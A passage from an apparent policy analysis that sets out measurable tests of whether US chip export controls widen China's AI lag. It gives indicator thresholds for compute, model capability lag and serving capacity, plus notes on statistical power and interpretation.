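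| Chinese hardware | Lag of the best model trained wholly on Chinese chips | Longer than for other Chinese models | End of 2027 | No longer |
| Models | Average lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index and on private tests | Up by about 3 months | Records from mid-2027 to the end of 2028 | Up by less than 1 month |
| Use | Compute for serving users in China, in H100-equivalents | Below 1.2 million | April 2028 | 1.6 million or more |

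The compute row uses 2027 because Rhodium's scenarios are far apart that year but overlap by 2030. The three months predicted for models is the estimated effect of doubling the ratio from 6 to 12. The result that would count as failure for use is roughly what China would reach if the 431,000 H100-equivalents of April 2026 grew at the rate IFP expected for China's total compute before the rental rule. The fourth row comes from Chan, who calls models trained entirely on domestic chips "the real benchmark going forward". Triolo considers 2027 the critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain such training.

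The test of models could still give the wrong result by chance. With seven Chinese records before the rule and seven after, a real increase of three months would be measured as less than one month about 3% of the time if the standard deviation is two months, and 11% of the time if it is three. Results between the prediction and the failing value should count as inconclusive.

Whoever runs the test has to use a fixed version of each index. GAO would be a reasonable choice, given its past work on the supercomputer thresholds. If Washington allows large chip sales again, the test can no longer show what denial achieves, though the reversal would itself be evidence about how durable the lead was.

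The rows also have to be read together. If the lag grows but the compute ratio doesn't, the cause is probably the defences against distillation or faster American progress. If the ratio rises but the lag doesn't change, the controls have kept chips from China without slowing its best models, perhaps because spillover has increased. The strongest evidence for chip denial would be a higher ratio combined with a longer lag and longer delays at the labs that had depended most on rented chips.
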